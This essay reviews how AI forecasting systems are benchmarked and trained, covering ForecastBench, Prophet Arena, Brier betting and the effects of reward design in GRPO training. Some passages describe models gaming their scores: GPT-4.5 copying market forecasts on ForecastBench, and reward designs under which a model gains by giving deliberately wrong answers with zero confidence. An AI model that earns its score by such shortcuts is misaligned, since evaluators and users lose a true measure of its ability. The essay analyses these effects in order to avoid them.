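The Forecasting Research Institute's benchmark, ForecastBench, avoids most of these problems by asking only about the future. It compares AI systems with *superforecasters*, people with exceptional records in forecasting tournaments. *How well can large language models predict the future?* (Bastani, Kučinskas and Karger, 2025) describes a test in which the systems answer 500 questions every two weeks. Software generates 250 of them from data series, such as exchange rates and counts of riots, and the other 250 come from prediction markets and forecasting sites, with the two halves counting equally.

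Systems that entered at different times faced different questions, so the institute adjusts each Brier score for difficulty. On market questions, it measures difficulty by the squared error of the market's forecast. The leaderboard now converts the result to an index. Epoch AI explains that a score of 100% is perfect, 50% is an uninformed guess and 0% is as wrong as possible.

In October 2025 the superforecasters led with a score of 0.081, against 0.101 for the best AI model (lower is better). By July 2026 the lead had nearly gone, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*. The top system, from Cassi AI, was statistically indistinguishable from the superforecasters (p = 0.41), and so were entries from xAI and Google DeepMind (p between 0.14 and 0.16). Cassi's system was also the first to rank above the superforecasters'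 median forecast on market questions. Lightning Rod, an AI company, reported that the superforecasters still ranked first overall that month, with an index of 69.3.

The comparison is indirect because the superforecasters last took part in 2024, and the institute extrapolates from their scores on those questions. It planned a new round for autumn 2026. In Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench*, one respondent objects that, with new AI systems entering every two weeks, one will eventually beat the human score by chance. Good Judgment sells superforecasters' forecasts, so it has an interest in the result, but the objection is sound. If 20 systems were exactly as good as the superforecasters, about half would rank above them by chance.

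*FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports a similar result from a direct contest, in which ten professionals from the forecasting site Metaculus beat a team of the ten best bots by 0.26 points per question. Chance could easily explain that gap (p = 0.935). The professionals still took the top four individual places, but a year earlier they had won by 20 points. *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026) concludes that AI forecasters now equal or beat the best humans on traditional questions, and that general-purpose models are about six months behind the specialised systems.

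An AI model can score well on market questions without doing much forecasting. GPT-4.5, the best AI model of October 2025, had the market's forecasts in its prompt and largely repeated them. Bastani and colleagues found a correlation of 0.994 between its answers and the market's, and 26 of its 122 answers were identical to the market's. Because markets are accurate, repeating their forecasts gave it a good Brier score.

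### How many questions it takes to separate two models

Suppose the true chances of a set of events range evenly from 10% to 90%. Model A forecasts each chance exactly. Model B is always off by 10 percentage points, too high or too low at random. Both answer the same independent questions. The table shows how many they must answer before the expected gap between their scores reaches two standard errors. For the two profit rows, each model buys one contract per question on whichever side its forecast implies is too cheap, and the market's prices are also too high or too low at random.

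| Measure | Expected gap | Questions needed |
|---|---|---|
| Brier score | 0.01 | 315 |
| Profit, when prices are off by 5 points | 5 cents a question | 630 |
| Calibration error, with ten equally full bins | about 0.02 | roughly 2,000 |
| Accuracy | 1.25 percentage points | 3,200 |
| Profit, when prices are off by 2 points | 2 cents a question | 3,900 |

The difference between the models' Brier scores averages 0.1² = 0.01 per question, with a standard deviation of 2 × 0.1 × √0.197 = 0.089, where 0.197 is the average of p(1 − p). The average difference therefore equals two standard errors at (2 × 0.089 / 0.01)², or about 315, questions.

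Accuracy needs ten times as many questions as the Brier score because the models favour different sides on only one question in eight. Those questions are all close, and A is right on 55% of them and B on 45%. If B's errors shrink to 5 percentage points, the Brier score needs about 1,260 questions and accuracy about 25,600.

Calibration error is noisy even for a perfect forecaster. With 1,000 questions split evenly into ten bins, model A has an expected error of about 0.035 from chance alone. Betting profit depends on the market as well as the models, since even a model that knows the true probabilities can earn little when contracts are already priced accurately.

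An evaluator with exactly these numbers of questions would still miss the gap about half the time. Doubling the numbers raises the chance of detecting it to about 80%. Real models can be closer than A and B. In Gu and colleagues' data, Claude Fable 5 beat the market's quadratic score (a form of the Brier score) by 0.0039 over 1,140 events, with a 95% interval from 0.0008 to 0.0073.

Related questions provide less evidence than the same number of independent ones. Good Judgment's *Superforecasters Outscored Polymarket on the 2026 Senate Races* (2026) reports Brier scores of 0.086 for the superforecasters and 0.101 for the prediction market Polymarket on 16 races, counting the undecided Alaska race as a Democratic win. The two favoured different candidates only in Iowa, where the superforecasters gave the Democrat 52% and Polymarket 43%. Iowa, Ohio and Michigan account for nearly three quarters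 of the gap in scores. Democrats won all three, and the superforecasters had given each of them a higher chance than Polymarket did, so one national swing could explain most of the superforecasters' lead.

### Prophet Arena

Prophet Arena, a benchmark by Yang and colleagues, measures Brier score, calibration and betting returns. It covers 1,367 events on Kalshi that resolved before 11 October 2025, with 72,136 yes-or-no markets. Every model received the same news and market prices. The researchers excluded forecasts made less than three hours before an event resolved, when access to breaking news matters more than reasoning.

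Each model's returns come from betting a dollar in every market on the side, "yes" or "no", with the higher ratio of the model's probability to the price. The table includes the five models from the first section, all since superseded, and adds the market's prices.

| Forecaster | Brier score | Calibration error | Return per dollar staked |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 0.184 | 0.042 | 94.3 cents |
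| Market prices | 0.187 | 0.069 | 89.9 cents |
| Grok-4 | 0.189 | 0.043 | 86.4 cents |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.194 | 0.041 | 90.9 cents |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.197 | 0.067 | 88.3 cents |
| Llama-4-Scout | 0.219 | 0.060 | 80.5 cents |

The market ranks second on the Brier score and last on calibration. Its prices matched the observed frequencies less closely than the models' forecasts did, but contained more information than most of them. The Brier scores have margins of error of 0.005 to 0.008, so the top few places are uncertain.

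GPT-5 had a slightly better Brier score than the market but still lost nearly 6 cents on the dollar. If prices equalled the true chances, and a "yes" and a "no" contract together cost exactly $1, even random bets would break even on average. The market's own return of 89.9 cents is hard to interpret, but it probably reflects buying "yes" every time. The market's probabilities are its prices, so both sides have the same expected return under those probabilities, and the rule as stated breaks ties in favour of "yes".

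Several of the models beat the market when forecasting well before an event, but the market overtook them in the final hours. About 76% of the events were in sports, although Yang and colleagues found similar patterns after reweighting the categories.

Under this betting rule, a model that says 51% when the price is 50 cents stakes as much as one that says 99%.

### An accurate forecaster who loses and an inaccurate one who profits

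Gu and colleagues, who include three of the Prophet Arena researchers, looked for a betting rule that turns better forecasts into profit. They begin with three examples in which familiar rules fail to do this. In the first two, the event has three possible outcomes, and the forecaster's total squared error is smaller than the market's.

| | Outcome 1 | Outcome 2 | Outcome 3 | Expected squared distance from the truth |
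|---|---|---|---|---|
| **First example:** forecast | 64% | 32% | 4% | 0.918 |
| Market price | 80% | 10% | 10% | 0.980 |
| True chance | 10% | 10% | 80% | – |
| **Second example:** forecast | 61% | 39% | 0% | 1.120 |
| Market price | 10% | 89% | 1% | 1.332 |
| True chance | 5% | 10% | 85% | – |

In the first example, the forecaster bets by the Kelly criterion, spending 64% of her money on outcome 1, 32% on outcome 2 and 4% on outcome 3. A dollar buys her 0.8, 3.2 and 0.4 contracts, which pay an average of 0.1 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 3.2 + 0.8 × 0.4 = 72 cents, for an average loss of 28 cents. She buys contracts in proportion to her forecast divided by the price, so her mistake on the 10-cent third contract outweighs her better judgment about the 80-cent first one.

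In the second example, she bets only on the outcome where she disagrees most with the market. This is outcome 1, where the gap is 51 percentage points, compared with 50 for outcome 2. She pays 10 cents for a contract worth 5 cents. If she had bet against outcome 2 instead, she would have sold a contract worth 10 cents for 89 cents.

The third example is the yes-or-no case from the theory section. A forecaster says the chance is 90% and still profits at a price of 50 cents, because the true chance is 60%.

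The first two failures require at least three outcomes. With a single yes-or-no contract, a forecaster who is closer to the truth than the market is on the profitable side of the price. But over several questions, a forecaster can be closer to the truth than the market on average and still lose money. Suppose all prices are 50 cents. On nine questions she says 55% and the true probability is 45%. On a tenth she says 90% and is exactly right. Her total squared distance from the true probabilities is 0.09, against 0.1825 for the market. If she buys one contract on each question, she expects to lose 5 cents on each of the first nine and gain 40 cents on the tenth, for a net loss of 5 cents.

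### Where the profit comes from

Gu and colleagues' solution is to let the score determine the size of the bet. Let p be the forecast, q the price and y the outcome. With G as the convex curve behind a proper score, the score is S(p, y) = G(p) + (y − p)G′(p). The trader buys s = G′(p) − G′(q) contracts, or sells them if s is negative. Her score minus the market's is

S(p, y) − S(q, y) = G(p) − G(q) + (y − p)G′(p) − (y − q)G′(q).

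Writing y − p as (y − q) + (q − p) and collecting terms gives

S(p, y) − S(q, y) = s(y − q) − [G(q) − G(p) − (q − p)G′(p)].

The term s(y − q) is her profit if she trades at price q. The bracket is the *divergence* D between price and forecast. It can't be negative, because it is the height of a convex curve above one of its tangents. A large order also pushes the price against the trader, and this extra cost is the *liquidity loss* L. Averaging over outcomes gives

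**expected profit = score gap + D − L.**

For the Brier score, s is 2(p − q) and D is (p − q)². In the third example, she buys 0.8 "yes" contracts. The score gap is 0.1² − 0.3² = −0.08 and the divergence is 0.4² = 0.16, so she expects to earn −0.08 + 0.16 = 0.08. Gu and colleagues count both outcomes, so she also sells 0.8 "no" contracts, which doubles both terms and raises her expected earnings to −0.16 + 0.32 = 0.16.

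She makes that profit only if she can trade at 50 cents. Some older prediction markets used an *automated market maker*, a formula that raises the price with every purchase. If the formula comes from the Brier score, her order moves the price from 50 to 90 cents, and she pays an average of 20 cents extra per contract. The liquidity loss is then 0.32, equal to the divergence, and she loses 0.16. Under this design, profit always equals the score gap. Kalshi and Polymarket instead match buyers with sellers, so a small trader may barely move the price.

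A forecaster who beats the market on the chosen score can expect a profit as long as D is at least as large as L. Brier betting turns the 5-cent loss on the ten questions into a gain of 27.5 cents, because she bets eight times as much on the tenth question as on each of the others. It also earns an expected 14 cents in the first three-outcome example and 72 cents in the second. Gu and colleagues prove that their rule is essentially the only one with this guarantee. The rule doesn't maximise profit or limit risk, and nobody can know beforehand that a forecaster will beat the market.

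### Tests on AI forecasts and with real money

Gu and colleagues tested the rule on 94,453 forecasts by 18 AI models, counting different prompts for the same model separately. They simulated trades at the bid and ask prices recorded on Kalshi and Polymarket, assuming the bets didn't move those prices. The table gives each part of the profit from Brier betting as a percentage of the money staked.

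| Model | Score gap | Divergence | Return |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro (prompt B) | +11.7 | +27.2 | +38.9% |
| Claude Fable 5 | +12.3 | +16.7 | +29.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | +10.9 | +15.9 | +26.7% |
| GPT-5.5 (prompt B) | −15.4 | +32.2 | +16.8% |
| GPT-5.4 | −65.0 | +64.8 | −0.2% |
| Gemma 4 31B | −52.4 | +45.6 | −6.8% |

Five of the 18 beat the market's score by a statistically significant margin, and all five made money, returning 26% to 39%. Five others made money despite scoring worse than the market, although only GPT-5.5 with prompt B did so significantly.

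Model B from the sample-size example shows how this can happen. When prices are off by 5 points and B is off by 10, B's Brier score is 0.0075 worse than the market's. But its errors are unrelated to the market's, so it disagrees with the price by 15 points when it is on the right side and only 5 when it is on the wrong side. The divergence averages 0.0125, and subtracting the score gap leaves a profit of 0.005 per question. Model A, which knows every probability exactly, earns the same amount. Random errors worsen the score gap and raise the divergence equally, so they don't reduce the average profit from Brier betting. They tie up more money, though, because B has to buy twice as many contracts as A for the same profit.

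Returns depended as much on the betting rule as on the model. For Claude Fable 5, the published differences imply a return of about 2% from equal bets on every market and a loss of about 19% from betting on the largest gap in each event. Kelly betting lost the entire bankroll.

The Kelly result is weak evidence, however. Gu and colleagues give the share of money to stake as |p − q|/(1 − q), where p is the forecast and q is the price. This is correct for a bet on "yes", but for a bet on "no" the divisor should be q. If the forecast is 50% and the price is 90 cents, their formula gives a stake of four times the trader's money, while the correct stake is 44% of it. If their simulation used the formula as printed, it would have ruined traders who might have survived with correct Kelly stakes.

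The researchers also built four artificial forecasters with identical Brier scores but different patterns of disagreement with the market. Brier betting returned between 38% and 49% when all four beat the market by the same margin, and lost between 30% and 77% when all four trailed it by the same margin.

Calibration did not predict betting returns any better. In a separate comparison of older models, seven with an average calibration error of 0.024 lost 8.6%, while three with an average error of 0.082 lost 7.2%. The two groups answered different numbers of questions, and each model used whichever of three betting rules suited it best, so the small difference in losses may mean little.

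In the real-money pilot, a Gemini 3 agent started with $200 and traded on Kalshi for 26 days in April and May 2026. It filled 236 orders in 129 markets, paid $26.31 in fees and finished with $360.67, a return of 80%. Without its three best and three worst trades, the return was 24%. The Sharpe ratio was 3.35, with a 90% interval from 0.90 to 6.12. Nicole Kagan, one of the five researchers, works at Kalshi Research, and an exchange benefits when people believe they can trade profitably on it. Gu and colleagues present the pilot only as a check that the method can work despite fees and thin markets, and a month of trading with $200 can't show more than that.

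### Knowing something the market doesn't

One of the agent's trades shows how returns depend on the market price as well as the forecast. In late April 2026 a contract asked whether the US president would sign any executive orders between 19 and 25 April. "Yes" cost 66 cents. The agent noticed that a widely reported order was dated 18 April, a day too early to count, and cut its forecast to 31%. It bought "no" at 37 cents, the president signed no orders that week, and the agent made $19.23. The forecast was profitable because other traders had apparently missed the date. If "yes" had already cost 31 cents, the same forecast would have earned nothing, though its Brier score would have been the same.

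The reverse holds for GPT-4.5, which copied market forecasts on ForecastBench. It scored well because its probabilities were close to what happened, but a reader has to compare them with the market's to see that the model added almost nothing. Someone who can look up the market price has no use for such a model. If no market covers a person's question, the model has no price to copy, so she can't tell from its score whether it would help her.

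Calculating betting returns also requires a market price. Nobody trades contracts on whether the rains will fail in one farmer's district, but an evaluator with a record of forecasts and harvests can still compute a Brier score, check calibration and estimate what the forecasts were worth to the farmer.

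## Training experiments in which the score is the reward

Developers can also use a record of forecasts and outcomes to train a forecaster. *Future-as-Label* (Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues, 2026) describes a typical procedure. A language model gets a question and only the news published before a cutoff date, reasons about the question and outputs a probability. A second model, which can read later news, determines what happened. Developers choose events that happened after the model's original training data ends but are already over, so they don't have to wait for outcomes.

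A single reward is a poor measure of a forecast's quality, because a sensible forecast scores badly when something unlikely happens. The model therefore answers each question several times, and each forecast's *advantage* is its reward minus the average reward for that question. Training makes the reasoning behind forecasts with positive advantages more likely and that behind forecasts with negative advantages less likely. Researchers call this method *group relative policy optimization* (GRPO).

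Suppose the model samples forecasts of 55%, 70%, 90% and 30%. The table shows each forecast's advantage if the event happens, and its average advantage over many such questions if the true chance is 70%.

| Forecast | Right or wrong, event happens | Brier, event happens | Log, event happens | Right or wrong, average | Brier, average | Log, average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 55% | +0.25 | −0.004 | −0.03 | +0.10 | +0.03 | +0.09 |
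| 70% | +0.25 | +0.11 | +0.21 | +0.10 | +0.06 | +0.13 |
| 90% | +0.25 | +0.19 | +0.46 | +0.10 | +0.02 | −0.02 |
| 30% | −0.75 | −0.29 | −0.64 | −0.30 | −0.10 | −0.20 |

When an event happens, the Brier and log rewards reinforce a forecast of 90% more than one of 55% or the honest forecast of 70%. The 70% forecast earns the highest average reward only once training also includes similar events that didn't happen. The right-or-wrong reward always gives forecasts of 55% and 90% the same reward.

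Rewarding a model only for getting the direction right can favour exaggeration, because the model's sampled forecasts vary. Suppose an event has a 60% chance of happening. Any forecast above 50% has the same expected hit rate, whether it is 55% or 80%. If the model's forecasts are normally distributed around 55% with a standard deviation of 10 points, 31% of them fall below 50%, and the expected hit rate is 54%. If they are centred on 80% with the same spread, almost none fall below 50%, and the expected hit rate is about 60%. Training on the hit rate would therefore push the model towards 80%.

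Levy (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Event Forecasting*, argues that single outcomes are too noisy a signal. A model that correctly gives a die a one-in-six chance of landing on six never gets the maximum reward, and when a six comes up, a forecast of 100% scores higher. To test the effect of this noise, Levy took school maths problems with answers between 25 and 75, treated each answer as the percentage chance of a "yes", and randomly drew a "yes" or "no" with that probability. In one run, a model trained on these draws did nearly as well as one trained on the true answers, but in another it ended up closer to a model rewarded only for correct formatting.

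Levy removed the noise by using prediction-market prices instead of outcomes as the target, but training a model to match prices doesn't reward it for finding where the market is wrong. Levy's test also measured closeness to market prices, so it can't show whether the model predicted events any better.

### How much of the improvement is calibration?

*Future-as-Label* used the log score to train Qwen3-32B, an open-weight model, on 5,120 questions, with four forecasts per question. On 293 Metaculus questions, the model's Brier score fell from 0.247, barely better than always forecasting 50%, to 0.179, and its calibration error fell from 0.218 to 0.104. A model seven times as large had a Brier score of 0.211 without this training.

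A simple statistical correction might have achieved much of this improvement. Shifting the forecasts in each bin so that their average matches the observed frequency lowers the Brier score by the average squared gap, which is at least the square of the calibration error. For the untrained model, that square is 0.218² = 0.047, or 70% of the improvement from training. This estimate is somewhat generous because the correction is fitted to the test questions. But Turtel and colleagues compared their model only with untrained models and the median of seven untrained forecasts, so it isn't clear how much training adds beyond recalibration.

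An experiment with a search agent separates the two kinds of improvement more directly. Ye, Zhang and colleagues (*AlphaBet*, 2026) trained GLM-4.5-Air to search for news and forecast the same event on several dates, scoring every forecast against the final outcome. The questions could have more than two answers, so the Brier score sums the squared errors across all of them. Training lowered it from 0.731 to 0.626 and raised accuracy from 42% to 51%. Training on one date per event instead of several gave a Brier score of 0.668.

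Ye and colleagues then saved the articles that the agent had found before and after training, and gave each set to models that couldn't search. The trained agent's articles improved those models' scores by 0.011 to 0.016. With the articles held fixed, replacing the untrained model with the trained one improved the score by about 0.06. Most of the gain therefore came from turning evidence into better probabilities. Even so, the trained agent's log score was 0.40 worse than the crowd's.

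Developers also have to make sure the agent can't earn its reward by copying a market price, as GPT-4.5 did on ForecastBench. *Do Your Own Research* (2026) describes an agent trained on the Brier score without access to tools for looking up market prices, so it had to rely on research and prior knowledge. *FutureWorld* (2026) describes a slower method, which trains agents on events that haven't happened yet. The system stores each forecast, adds the reward once the outcome is known, then updates the model. Three open-source agents improved in accuracy, probability scores and calibration over successive rounds.

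### Five proper scores, one base model

These studies each trained on a score but tested few alternatives. In *How Proper Scoring Rules Shape LLM Forecasting*, Turtel and colleagues trained five copies of the open-weight model GPT-OSS-120B, changing only the reward. The rewards were the log, Brier and spherical scores and two beta scores, which give more weight to users with particular decision thresholds. The 7,076 training questions and 965 test questions came from news about politics, economics, business, science and sports, with horizons of 7 to 90 days. Each model made eight forecasts per question during training.

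Each model made five forecasts per test question, and the table shows averages over all of them. Ranking is how often an event that happened received a higher probability than one that didn't, so random guessing would score 0.5 on average.

| Reward in training | Brier score | Log score | Calibration error | Ranking | Average length (tokens) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Log | 0.1653 | −0.513 | 0.043 | 0.741 | 454 |
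| Brier | 0.1648 | −0.519 | 0.057 | 0.751 | 1,089 |
| Spherical | 0.1680 | −0.527 | 0.054 | 0.735 | 363 |
| Beta(2,8) | 0.1677 | −0.522 | 0.045 | 0.737 | 790 |
| Beta(8,8) | 0.1731 | −0.554 | 0.095 | 0.737 | 2,692 |
| Untrained | 0.1861 | −0.559 | 0.110 | 0.725 | 663 |

All five trained models beat the untrained one on the Brier score by a statistically significant margin. The Brier-trained model had the best Brier score and ranking, and the log-trained model had the best log score and calibration.

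The results for the other three rewards don't support the conclusion that developers should train on the score they care about. The Brier-trained model had a better spherical score than the spherical-trained model, and the log-trained model did best on Beta(2,8). The model trained on Beta(8,8) had the worst Beta(8,8) score of the five.

Of the five rewards, Beta(8,8) is the closest to directional accuracy, and it barely distinguishes between low probabilities. If an event doesn't happen, a forecast of 5% earns 0.00008 more than a forecast of 15%, compared with 0.01 more under a Brier reward on the same scale. Only 28.5% of the test events happened, so low probabilities mattered a great deal. Training hardly improved the model's calibration.

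The differences among the other four are too small to rank them reliably. When Turtel and colleagues scored only one forecast per question, Beta(2,8) had the best Brier score, at 0.1653, and the top three were within 0.0002 of one another. They also repeated the training with three random seeds for the log and Brier rewards.

| Reward | Brier score, average of three seeds | Range | Calibration error | Log score | Ranking |
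|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Log | 0.1651 | 0.1638–0.1670 | 0.043 | −0.513 | 0.740 |
| Brier | 0.1662 | 0.1635–0.1682 | 0.066 | −0.524 | 0.740 |

On average, the log-trained models were slightly better even on the Brier score, but the gap of 0.0011 is much smaller than the variation between seeds. The log reward's advantage in calibration is clearer, though its worst seed had a larger calibration error (0.063) than the Brier reward's best seed (0.059).

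The other three rewards were each tested with only one seed, and all five shared the same training settings, which may have suited some rewards better than others. The models also wrote answers of very different lengths, so they didn't use equal amounts of computation. Three of the five researchers work at Lightning Rod, which sells forecasting technology, although the company has no obvious interest in which proper score performs best.

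### Bias, information and noise

Two models can have similar Brier scores for different reasons. Turtel and colleagues use a statistical model that divides a difference in Brier scores into three parts: bias, information and noise. *Bias* means that the probabilities are too high or too low overall. *Information* is the variation in a model's forecasts related to what happens, and *noise* is the rest. If a model gives the same question 20% on one attempt and 40% on the next, with no new evidence, the difference is noise.

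The table shows how much each part contributed to the improvement over the untrained model, as a percentage of that model's Brier score. Negative numbers mean the part got worse.

| Reward | Less bias | More information | Less noise | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Log | 6.1 | 1.3 | 2.6 | 10.0 |
| Brier | 5.8 | 3.7 | 0.4 | 9.9 |
| Spherical | 6.4 | 2.2 | −0.4 | 8.1 |
| Beta(2,8) | 6.6 | 1.9 | 0.4 | 8.9 |
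| Beta(8,8) | 3.7 | 3.7 | −1.6 | 5.8 |

Reduced bias accounted for the largest part of the gain in every case except Beta(8,8), where information contributed equally. The trained models gave low probabilities much more often than the untrained model, so they had probably learned that most of the events in these questions don't happen. Telling the untrained model the base rate might have achieved some of this improvement without training.

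The log and Brier rewards produced almost the same total improvement, but the log-trained model was less noisy and the Brier-trained model used more information. This difference held across the three seeds, unlike the ranking by Brier score. It could matter to users, because averaging several forecasts reduces noise but can't add information. Someone who acts on a single forecast may do better with the log-trained model, while someone who can combine several may prefer the Brier-trained one. Taking the median of five forecasts put the Brier-trained model ahead on both scores, but only narrowly and with one seed. This breakdown of the improvement also assumes that the forecasts follow a particular statistical distribution, and its estimated totals differ from the observed improvements by one or two percentage points.

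### Why the same optimum produces different models

Every strictly proper score is best in expectation when the model reports the true probability, but none of these models learned to do that. Each was trained on at most 6,400 outcomes, from 200 steps of 32 questions. Its final predictions depended on how strong a training signal its reward had provided.

In the example with four forecasts, the log reward penalizes overconfidence more strongly than the Brier reward does. Under the log reward, the 90% forecast has an advantage of −1.14 if the event doesn't happen, 2.5 times the size of its positive advantage if the event does happen. Under the Brier reward, the ratio is 2.1. Beta(8,8) gives almost no incentive to choose one forecast near zero over another.

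Training also can't adjust a model's forecast for one question without affecting others, because the same weights produce all of them. It has to trade off errors, and the score determines which ones matter most. Elliott and colleagues found the same effect in much simpler statistical models that couldn't represent the true probabilities.

### Rewarding correct answers and honest confidence

Developers usually train reasoning models with a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, compared this with a reward that also scores the model's confidence. The model gives an answer and a probability q that it is correct. If c is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, the reward is

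c − (q − c)².

They trained Qwen2.5-7B on HotpotQA questions, which require combining facts from several paragraphs, and removed some of those paragraphs to create uncertainty. The table also gives averages for six other question sets that the models had not trained on.

| Training | Accuracy, HotpotQA | Calibration error, HotpotQA | Accuracy, other tests | Calibration error, other tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
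| None | 39.7% | 0.53 | 53.3% | 0.40 |
| Correctness only | 63.0% | 0.37 | 53.9% | 0.46 |
| Correctness and Brier | 62.1% | 0.03 | 56.2% | 0.21 |

Training on a score for confidence as well as correctness reduced accuracy on HotpotQA by less than one percentage point and nearly eliminated the calibration error. The model trained on correctness alone almost always reported 90–100% confidence, and its confidence was no better than chance at separating right answers from wrong ones. On the unfamiliar tests, its calibration was worse than before training.

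The comparison is a little uneven because the correctness-only model was not trained to state its confidence. Prompting it to analyse its uncertainty first lowered its calibration error only to 0.34, so the reward accounts for most of the difference. Training a second model to estimate the first one's confidence lowered the error to 0.07. The combined reward left much room to improve resolution. The model trained with it had a Brier score of 0.21 on HotpotQA, while stating 62% for every answer would have scored 0.235.

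The correctness term is essential. Suppose the model's best answer has a chance p of being right and the model reports a confidence of q = p. The Brier term alone averages −p(1 − p), so an uncertain answer earns less than a deliberately wrong one with a confidence of zero. When Damani and colleagues trained on this term alone, accuracy fell to zero and calibration became perfect. Adding the correctness term c raises the average reward to p², which increases with p.

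Replacing the Brier term with the log score brings the problem back. For an answer with probability p of being right, the average reward becomes p + p ln p + (1 − p) ln(1 − p), which is negative when p is below about 0.65. In those cases the model does better by giving a deliberately wrong answer with zero confidence, which earns 0. In a guessing game designed to be very uncertain, the log-trained model stopped giving valid answers, while the Brier-trained one was right 34% of the time. On HotpotQA the log-trained model didn't collapse, but it was slightly worse on accuracy and calibration. A yes-or-no forecaster can't exploit this loophole, because it doesn't choose which event to forecast.

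The answers to HotpotQA questions are already known. In *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning To Predict the Future*, Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025) made a similar comparison using forecasts of real events, such as who would become prime minister of Ukraine. They trained Qwen3-8B on about 50,000 questions generated from news articles. When rewarded for correctness alone, the model was so overconfident that it would have scored better by always stating 0% confidence.

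Chandak and colleagues use the name "Brier reward" for the combined reward that Damani and colleagues used. Training with it fixed the calibration, but the model answered "Unknown" with almost no confidence in about 40% of cases, because the reward gives little incentive to attempt difficult questions. If the chance p of a correct answer rises from 2% to 6%, the average reward, p², rises only from 0.0004 to 0.0036. Adding a second point for correctness makes the average reward p + p², which rises from 0.020 to 0.064. With this reward, "Unknown" fell to about 4% of answers, accuracy improved, and the confidence score was as good as before. The extra point doesn't distort the stated confidence because it depends only on the answer.

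### Dividing by the spread turns a proper score into a directional one

The original version of GRPO has another step that can undo the benefit of a proper score. After subtracting the group's average reward, it divides the result by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. This puts easy and hard problems on a similar scale in maths and coding, but in forecasting the spread of rewards depends on the outcome, so the division gives some outcomes more weight than others.

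Let q be the true chance of an event, and let σ₁ and σ₀ be the spreads of the rewards when it happens and when it doesn't. Ye and colleagues prove that, in large groups, training pushes the model towards

(q/σ₁) / [q/σ₁ + (1 − q)/σ₀]

instead of q. In the example with four forecasts, σ₁ is 0.18 and σ₀ is 0.26 under the Brier reward, so a true chance of 70% becomes a target of 77%.

The distortion grows as the forecasts converge. If they are all close to p, σ₁ is proportional to 1 − p and σ₀ to p, and the target becomes

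target odds = true odds × current odds.

Once a model correctly forecasts 70%, its target becomes 84%. When it reaches 84%, the target becomes 93%, and so on. If the true chance is exactly 50%, the target equals the current forecast, so nothing corrects a forecast that is too high or too low. The formula holds for every smooth, strictly proper score because the slopes of the two rewards always have the ratio 1 − p to p.

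*When Rewards Depend on the Group, GRPO Plays a Tournament* (2026) points out that when a group has only two forecasts, dividing by the spread of their rewards keeps only the sign of the difference. The proper score then becomes purely directional. If an event has a 70% chance and the model samples forecasts of 70% and 90%, the higher forecast scores better 70% of the time, and the larger margin by which it loses the other 30% no longer counts.

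Bereket and Leskovec (*Uncalibrated Reasoning*, 2025) demonstrated the effect on 10,000 artificial questions with known probabilities, using the log score as the reward. With the division, the model ended up predicting 1% whenever the true chance was below 50% and 99% whenever it was above. They then trained Qwen3-4B to predict the results of real gene-editing experiments.

| Test | Calibration error with division | Calibration error without division | Accuracy with division | Accuracy without division |
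|---|---|---|---|---|
| Artificial questions | 0.239 | 0.002 | 75% | 75% |
| Gene-editing experiments | 0.292 | 0.036 | 67% | 68% |

A developer who checked only accuracy would have missed the problem. Ye and colleagues found the same pattern in news forecasts with both Brier and log rewards. The division steadily worsened the probabilities without significantly changing accuracy, and it mostly harmed calibration rather than resolution.

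Turtel, Franklin and colleagues (2025), in *Outcome-based Reinforcement Learning to Predict the Future*, had already removed the division when training a 14-billion-parameter model on Polymarket questions with a Brier reward. With the division, 39.3% of forecasts were below 10% or above 90%, compared with 7.9% without it. Extreme forecasts aren't necessarily wrong, but the model gave a probability of exactly 1 in an answer that included the caveat that it might be missing something. Removing the division also made some answers switch between English and Chinese or turn into gibberish, so the researchers added penalties for such text.

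### Direction and profit as rewards

None of these experiments compares a model rewarded for predicting the direction of economic or price changes with an otherwise identical model rewarded by a proper score. Chandak and colleagues come closest, but their correctness reward is for naming the right person or place. AURA's reward for stock forecasts combines direction with size, and Guo and colleagues didn't test it against squared error.

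None of them trains a language model on betting profit or on the value of a user's decisions either. In the 2025 Polymarket study, Turtel and colleagues calculated profit only as a test. They simulated buying one contract on each of 1,265 questions, on whichever side was underpriced according to the model's forecast. Their two best models made $52 and $54 on stakes of about $430, while OpenAI's o1 made $39. The two models made a profit even though their Brier scores, 0.190 and 0.192, were much worse than the market's 0.151. Almost all the profit came from questions with a market price between 40% and 60%.

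Using that profit as the reward would be another form of directional training. If a contract costs 60 cents and the event happens, forecasts of 61% and 99% both earn 40 cents. The reward would train the model to put its forecast on the right side of the price, but not to report an accurate probability.

The result is different if the size of the bet depends on the forecast. A trader who uses Brier betting with an automated market maker based on the same score earns the market's Brier score minus her own. The market's score is the same for every forecast in a group, so it cancels out when GRPO subtracts the group's average reward. Training on this profit would therefore give the same advantages as training on the Brier score.

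## Experiments on people who use forecasts

Training a model to report honest probabilities achieves little if people read every "30%" as "no" and every "60%" as "yes". Researchers can test how people read forecasts by varying what participants see and paying them for good decisions. The results depend on the forecast's quality, its format and how much people rely on it, and many experiments change more than one of these at once.

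### Salting the roads

In *Uncertainty Forecasts Improve Weather-Related Decisions and Attenuate the Effects of Forecast Error*, Joslyn and LeClerc (2012) used a computer game to study the form of weather forecasts. LeClerc's dissertation, *Communicating Weather and Climate Uncertainty* (2014), gives a full account of experiments with the game. The players, all psychology students, managed a company that kept a town's roads free of ice. On each of 120 winter nights, they could spend $1,000 on salt. If they didn't and the temperature fell to freezing, the company paid a $6,000 penalty. The best policy was therefore to salt whenever the chance of freezing was above one in six (about 17%).

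Every player saw a predicted temperature, such as 35°F. One group also saw the chance of freezing as a percentage, and another saw it as a frequency ("20 out of 100 days like this"). A third group saw a recommendation to salt or not, which correctly applied the 17% threshold. The forecasts missed by an average of 3.3°F on half the nights and 6.5°F on the rest. LeClerc judged each decision by its expected cost, which removes the effect of luck. The table shows how much more the players' decisions cost than the best possible ones.

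| Forecast | Extra cost per night, smaller errors | Extra cost per night, larger errors | Trust (1 to 5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Temperature only | $140 | $521 | 2.14 |
| With recommendation | $127 | $459 | 2.21 |
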